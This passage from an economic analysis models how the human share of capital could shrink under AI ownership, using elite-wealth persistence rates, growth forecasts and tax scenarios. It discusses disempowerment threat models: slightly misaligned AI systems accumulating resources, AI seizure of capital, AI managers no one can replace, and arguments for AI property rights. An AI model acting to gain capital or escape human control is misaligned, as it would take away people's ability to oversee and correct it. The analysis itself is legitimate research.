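Davidson finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and he sees no reason why competition would force them to hand over ownership. An investor can let AI systems make every decision without oversight and still collect the profits.

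He adds that AI systems might not get rich even if they earned wages. Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run and earns $100. Its operator will make more copies, and so will other operators, until competition drives the wage down toward $10. That $10 pays for computing power, which people own. If wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax more than half of them and give the money to people.

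The tax would give less protection than low wages. Suppose people earn $70 billion from capital and AI agents earn $30 billion above their running costs. A 50 per cent tax on that $30 billion, paid out to people, would leave people with $85 billion and the agents with $15 billion. If people then spent half their income and the agents saved all of theirs, the agents would still acquire about a quarter of the new capital.

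Davidson gives good reasons to expect people to keep title to capital, but Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether title would still give people control. Davidson answers that an owner who hands decisions to an aligned AI system may get more of what they want, much as a patient may do better by trusting a good surgeon. Their main disagreement is therefore about alignment. Davidson thinks that if AI systems are aligned, extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people is about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone.

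He also sketches the version of the argument he finds most plausible, in which AI systems are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. People who let these systems pursue their own aims some of the time gain an advantage over more cautious people, even though humanity's overall position weakens. To justify this, they come to believe that AI systems deserve rights and resources. More careful investors keep their shares for a while but become a shrinking minority. In this scenario, a loss of control leads people to give up ownership voluntarily.

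AI systems that manage people's capital would have a role similar to that of the stewards who ran landed estates and the managers who run modern companies. Some stewards enriched themselves at their employers' expense, but the studies of landed families do not separate those losses from losses caused by debt, taxes and spending. Trustees' fees are easier to measure, but they go to other people, so the money remains in human ownership.

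American shareholders are better evidence for Davidson's view. They have had little say over most large companies since at least the time of Berle and Means, yet the portfolio of shares and bonds that Arnott and colleagues used returned 11 per cent a year between 1982 and 2014. Owners can therefore do well without much control. But these shareholders relied on courts and rival bidders to restrain managers, who were humans a board could dismiss. Their returns are much weaker evidence of how owners would do under AI managers that no one could replace.

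Luna's shop shows that people have begun to delegate whole businesses to AI systems, but not that they have lost control, because a person can still switch the agent off. Delaware's draft bill would require each applicant to swear that it can shut down its agent. Nobody has estimated how much of the world's capital people could still take back from AI managers in practice, which would be a useful measure of control.

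### Seizure and changes in property law

AI systems could also take capital by force, or a government could change the law in their favour. In either case, the human share could fall from nearly 100 per cent to a small fraction in a single step. A persistence rate cannot predict such a sudden change, because it describes gradual change under rules that stay roughly the same.

Past confiscations are a poor guide to how likely capital is to pass from humans to AI systems through confiscation, because human governments carried them out. Those governments still needed people to farm, fight and pay taxes, which limited how much they could take. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this limit might disappear if AI systems could do all these things.

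Owners could lose their property even if the law stayed the same. Shares and bank deposits exist mainly as digital records, and an owner who could no longer prove that a record was genuine might have no way to get the asset back.

A change in property law would probably give more warning than a seizure would. The state bans on AI personhood, which often passed by large majorities, show that American legislators currently oppose it. But a single new law could reverse that, and the growth-gap model would apply only from then on, starting from whatever capital AI systems had received.

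## Bounds on how fast the human share could fall

To estimate when the human share might fall, a forecaster needs to know how fast people would lose capital, how fast the economy will grow, and when AI systems will start to acquire their own capital. Nobody knows any of these, but using high and low values for each gives a range of outcomes, from no decline to a human share far below 1 per cent within 20 years.

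### Loss rates from past elites

The rates in this table measure different things, so their average would be meaningless. The surname and parent-child rates apply to the logarithm of a family's advantage. The rates for the other groups apply to their wealth relative to other people's or to their share of all wealth.

| Evidence | What falls | Fall per year | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florentine surnames, 1427–2011 | Logarithm of earnings advantage | 0.6% | Too slow if the families that vanished did worse |
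| English rare surnames, 1858–2012 | Logarithm of wealth advantage | 1.0% | Disputed; critics think group averages make it too slow |
| English fathers and children | Logarithm of wealth advantage | 2.3–2.8% | Too fast over several generations, because it includes luck |
| Danish parents and children | Logarithm of wealth advantage | 4.4% | Too fast, because it includes luck and most heirs had yet to inherit |
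| Fixed set of Forbes 400 families, 1986–2018 | Share of US household wealth | −0.6% (a gain) | Too favourable, because share prices boomed |
| Richest American families of 1918–68, to 2014 | Wealth relative to GDP per person | 4.0–7.8% | Too fast, because split fortunes drop off the lists |
| Southern slaveholders, 1860–70 | Wealth relative to equally rich neighbours | nearly 5% | Covers only the decade of a seizure |
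| English titled households, 1740–1875 | Share of personal wealth | 0.2% | Probably too slow; leaves out land |
| Richest 1% of Britons, 1918–82 | Share of all wealth | 2.0% | Too fast, because some wealth was hidden |
| Large confiscations, averaged over centuries | An elite's wealth | 0.2–0.8% | Rests on a handful of seizures |

Even within one source, the rate depends heavily on the period measured. Arnott and colleagues find that the richest American families of 1918 gained 1.9 per cent a year relative to GDP per person until 1930, during a boom in share prices. The richest families of 1930 then lost 6.0 per cent a year relative to GDP per person until 1957. The ten richest families of 1982 kept pace with GDP per person until 2014, again helped by rising share and bond prices.

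The calculations below mainly use a *b* of 0.75, the estimate from English surnames, because the surname data cover five generations and almost all of the period since industrialisation. They also use the Florentine 0.84 as a slower alternative and a parent–child figure of 0.45 as a faster one.

### Forecasts of economic growth

AI has so far added little to measured output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. The extra spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of it went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman calls the signs of these "debatable and not large", and Carollo, Crane and colleagues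 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find that the effect on productivity growth appears small so far.

Most economists expect growth to accelerate modestly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 per cent in typical official and private forecasts. Under the survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent and experts as a whole expected about 4 per cent.

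Other forecasts are many times higher. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year once AI can do nearly all work. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares growth scenarios from 2.19 per cent a year, barely above the historical trend, to 30 per cent. The 30 per cent figure comes from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach several doublings a year.

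According to Karger and colleagues, experts disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore not be enough to choose a growth path.

### Loss per year and loss per doubling

Past loss rates can carry over to a faster economy in two ways. On the per-year reading, people lose the same fraction of their share each year, however fast the economy grows. On the per-doubling reading, they lose the same fraction each time the economy doubles.

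Suppose that people keep 75 per cent of their share of capital every 30 years, and that AI systems get everything they lose. This is a shortcut, because in the surname studies *b* multiplies the logarithm of an advantage, and here it multiplies the share itself. It amounts to people handing over 0.96 per cent of their capital each year. On the per-year reading, the human share after 20 years is

0.75^(20/30) ≈ 83 per cent.

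For the per-doubling reading, the 30 years have to become doublings. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, roughly Britain's long-run rate over the period of the surname study, doubles 0.86 times in 30 years. People therefore keep 0.75^(1/0.86), or about 71.5 per cent, of their share per doubling. If the economy doubles every two years, it doubles ten times in 20 years, and the human share falls to

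0.715^10 ≈ 3.5 per cent.

The table gives the human share after 20 years on the per-doubling reading. On the per-year reading, every growth path has the figures in the top row.

| Growth per year | Doublings in 20 years | *b* = 0.84 | *b* = 0.75 | *b* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (past growth) | 0.6 | 89% | 83% | 59% |
| 2.5% (median survey forecast) | 0.7 | 87% | 79% | 51% |
| 4% (experts, rapid AI progress) | 1.1 | 79% | 68% | 35% |
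| 18% (Korinek's model) | 4.8 | 38% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | 7.6 | 21% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 10 | 13% | 3.5% | 0.01% |

The choice of reading hardly matters if growth stays below 4 per cent, but at 30 per cent people still own most capital under one reading and less than a tenth of it under another. The figures in the 0.84 column are probably too high in the lower rows. Florence's economy grew by much less than 2 per cent a year for most of those six centuries, so its elite lost more per doubling than the conversion assumes.

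AI's contribution to growth so far, an extra 0.6 per cent of GDP, is less than a hundredth of a doubling. At a *b* of 0.75, this growth would lower the human share by about 0.3 percentage points if AI systems could own what people lost.

The per-doubling figures also depend on a strong assumption about who gets the gains. If people keep 71.5 per cent of their share per doubling, AI systems take about 48 per cent of the growth that people's capital would otherwise have had. British and American elites lost ground to newcomers on roughly this scale only when the newcomers could own firms outright.

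The calculation assumes the worst case in only one respect, which is that all of the loss goes to AI systems. If those systems also earned returns 5 percentage points higher than people's, the human share after 20 years would be 73 per cent instead of 83, using the per-year reading and a *b* of 0.75. Yearly rates also don't limit how much capital could be seized in a day.

### What decides between the readings

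Some causes of decline depend on how much time passes. People die, marry, divide estates and pay inheritance tax about once a generation, whether the economy doubles once in that time or fifteen times. Other causes depend on how much the economy grows, because each doubling brings new firms and new kinds of capital that existing owners may not hold.

Causes that depend on calendar time account for much of the decline of elite families, but they mostly move wealth from some people to others. Causes tied to growth matter more for humanity as a whole. Good evidence that elite families' wealth declines with calendar time rather than with growth would therefore be weaker evidence that the human share of capital does so under AI growth.

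The growth gap depends on whether people base their spending on their wealth or their income. Suppose all capital earns 30 per cent a year and AI owners reinvest everything. If people spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year, it grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the AI owners' wealth. By the odds formula, the human share then takes about 230 years to fall from 99 per cent to one half. If people instead spend 30 per cent of their income, which is 9 per cent of their wealth, the gap is 9 points and the fall takes about 51 years.

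As in the earlier model with two owners, if owners spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, the human share takes the same time to fall at any return, which fits the per-year reading. If they spend a fixed fraction of their income, the fall takes the same number of doublings instead, so at a 5 per cent return the 51 years would become about 306.

Nekoei and Seim's study of Swedish heirs provides a little evidence for the per-year reading. Rich heirs earned much higher returns than ordinary heirs but drew out about the same fraction of their inheritance, so their spending seems to have followed their wealth more than their income. But the study covers only seven years and ordinary differences in returns, and people whose income had risen tenfold might well find new things to buy.

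Historical evidence is a poor test because nearly all of it comes from economies that grew by less than 5 per cent a year. The English surname estimates stayed fairly steady from 1858 to 2012, but so did long-run growth, so the estimates are consistent with both readings. In Florence, persistence may have fallen from 0.91 per generation before industrialisation to 0.5 recently, as the per-doubling reading would predict, but a steady latent status would explain the same data without any change in persistence.

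Wealth per person grew much faster in China, by 11.9 per cent a year between 2010 and 2017, and the fortunes of existing billionaires fell behind it by 2.5 per cent a year. At a *b* of 0.75, the per-year reading implies a loss of about 1 per cent a year and the per-doubling reading about 5.4 per cent, so the measured loss lies between them. This is weak evidence, because the sample is a few dozen people, and the fortunes of American and Russian billionaires grew faster than wealth per person over the same years.

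In Britain, politics seems to have affected the persistence of elite wealth more than growth did, since that wealth fell fastest during the wars and heavy taxes of the twentieth century.

### Starting share, returns and taxes

The next table shows how many years the human share takes to reach one half. It starts from the two spending rules at a 30 per cent return and changes one assumption at a time.

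| Change | People spend 2% of wealth | People spend 30% of income |
|---|---|---|
| None (AI owners start with 1%) | 230 | 51 |
| AI owners start with 0.1% | 345 | 77 |
| AI owners start with 10% | 110 | 24 |
| AI owners earn 1 point more | 153 | 46 |
| AI owners earn 5 points more | 66 | 33 |
| 1% yearly tax on AI owners' capital; people spend the revenue | 460 | 57 |
| 1% yearly tax on AI owners' capital; people keep the revenue as capital | never (levels off at 50%) | 59 (levels off at 11%) |

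The growth gap has the largest effect on timing. If AI owners start with a share ten times as large, the halfway point comes 120 years sooner when people spend little, but only 27 years sooner when they spend 30 per cent of their income. An extra 5 points of return for AI owners brings the halfway point forward by more than the larger starting share does when people spend little, but by less when they spend a lot, because the growth gap is then already wide.

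A return advantage of 5 points is not extreme. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that industrialists overtook landowners from a much smaller base because factories earned variable but much higher returns than land and could expand far more. The AI boom has already produced a wider gap. According to Furman, the value of seven companies at its centre has more than tripled since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the rest of the American stock market has risen by about half. This means the seven companies' value grew at least 17 per cent a year faster than the rest.

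If AI owners held a similar advantage permanently, a human share of 99 per cent would fall to half in about 27 years. But people own these seven companies, anyone can buy their shares, and a fall in share prices could erase much of the difference. A four-year boom is also weak evidence about the next thirty years.

Taxes have less effect on when the share falls than on where it ends up. Let τ be the yearly tax rate on AI owners' capital and γ the growth gap before tax. The tax slows the growth of AI owners' capital by τ. If people keep the revenue as capital, it also speeds up the growth of theirs by τ(1 − *h*)/*h*, where *h* is the human share. Together these come to τ/*h*, so they cancel the gap when

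*h* = τ/γ.

With a gap of 9 per cent, a tax of 1 per cent holds the human share at 11 per cent in the long run, and a tax of 4.5 per cent holds it at 50 per cent. A tax at least as high as the gap prevents any decline from 99 per cent. If people spend the revenue, the tax only narrows the gap, and the share still falls toward zero unless the tax closes the gap completely.

The form of redistribution therefore matters. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals by how much control over capital they give people. A universal basic income gives people cash, but they can influence companies only by voting in government elections. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, and "universal basic capital" gives each citizen shares or other assets directly. Under the proposal that gives people the most control, citizens would own particular machines fitted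 with kill switches, so they could turn them off much as workers go on strike.

All of these can support people's incomes, but a basic income preserves the human share only if people save some of it. Trammell and Ho point out that recipients could buy capital with it, though some may save too little. They also discuss the worry that a state might stop paying citizens whose work it no longer needs. They think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who do not work.

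### If only humans can own capital

As long as only people can own capital, directly or through firms and states, the human share measured by legal title stays at 100 per cent however the economy grows. Wealth can still become more concentrated among people. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, economists expect the richest tenth of American households to hold 80 per cent of household wealth by 2050. This could happen without people losing any wealth to AI systems.

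Delaying AI ownership of capital therefore has a large effect on the human share in a fast-growing economy. On the per-doubling reading, with a *b* of 0.75 and a doubling every two years, the human share is 3.5 per cent after 20 years if AI systems can acquire capital from the start. If the law bars them from doing so for the first ten years, the share is 19 per cent.

A change in the law could also remove some capital from human ownership at once. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems with lasting goals should have the right to hold property and earn wages. People would then no longer own those systems. In episode 48 of Filan's podcast (2026), he compares this to the end of slavery, after which former owners kept their other property. He expects people to continue owning land, companies and other parts of the AI supply chain, such as computing firms.

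How far the human share would fall on the day AI systems were freed depends on how statisticians classified them. Suppose they made up a fifth of the value of all capital. If they were counted as capital that owned itself, the human share would drop from 100 to 80 per cent. If they were no longer counted as capital, as happened with freed slaves, the human share would stay at 100 per cent because people would own all the remaining capital.

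AI systems might also return some of their earnings. Assadi argues that companies would try to train AI systems that want to repay what they cost to build, which would slow the shift of capital away from people.

### Published forecasts of the human share

Most writers on this subject predict a direction or an end point but no rate. The best-known forecast of people living off capital in a machine economy is by the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Age of Em*, he imagines that the first truly capable machines will be "ems", computer emulations of scanned human brains, which can be copied to do almost any job. He thinks the world economy might then double every few weeks.

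Hanson expects people to live outside the em economy as its retirees. In a summary of a chapter on ordinary humans, Hanson argues that people originally owned everything the em economy grew from, so as a group they could keep substantial wealth in property, shares, bonds and patents. Ems would have reason not to rob them, because theft on that scale would threaten the legal and financial system that ems also relied on. "Substantial wealth" could still be a very small share, and Hanson gives no percentage there.

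A critical Econlib review (2016) quotes Hanson's description of people "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement" far from the em cities. The reviewer finds it bizarre that Hanson also calls these people marginalised. The two descriptions are consistent if people are rich in absolute terms but own little of the economy.

How much people would still own depends on how they spend. Suppose the em economy doubles every month and ems reinvest everything they earn. If people spend 2 per cent of their wealth a year, their share takes 230 years to fall from 99 per cent to one half, as before. If they spend a tenth of their income, the same fall takes about five and a half years. If the worst-case rate of decline applies per doubling of the economy, their share halves roughly every two months.

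The human share under Hanson's forecast also depends on who counts as human. When Assadi asks whether a digital emulation of a human would count, Filan says yes. On that view, the human share would be 100 per cent even if emulations owned the entire economy.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) forecast that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, while most people become much better off through other income, such as investments. Living standards could rise in this way even if the human share of capital falls.

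Assadi thinks people could remain secure as pure rentiers alongside AI owners if AI systems join the economy gradually. Each AI system would know that newer ones might make it obsolete, so it would not want to set a precedent that the powerful may take property from the useless. He cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 per cent. Filan objects that AI systems could take property only from owners who contribute nothing, which would not alarm the AI systems that still do useful work. Assadi replies that those systems expect to stop being useful eventually and will want to keep their savings when they do.

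This argument concerns only seizure. Even if it is right, people could lose most of their share lawfully if AI-owned capital grew faster than theirs. Zvi expects this to happen. He argues that capital directed by AI systems would earn the best returns, so AI systems would end up controlling all capital if they were allowed to own it. He gives no date. If AI-owned capital grew 9 per cent a year faster, the human share would fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about a century. With a gap of 2 per cent, the same fall would take about 460 years.
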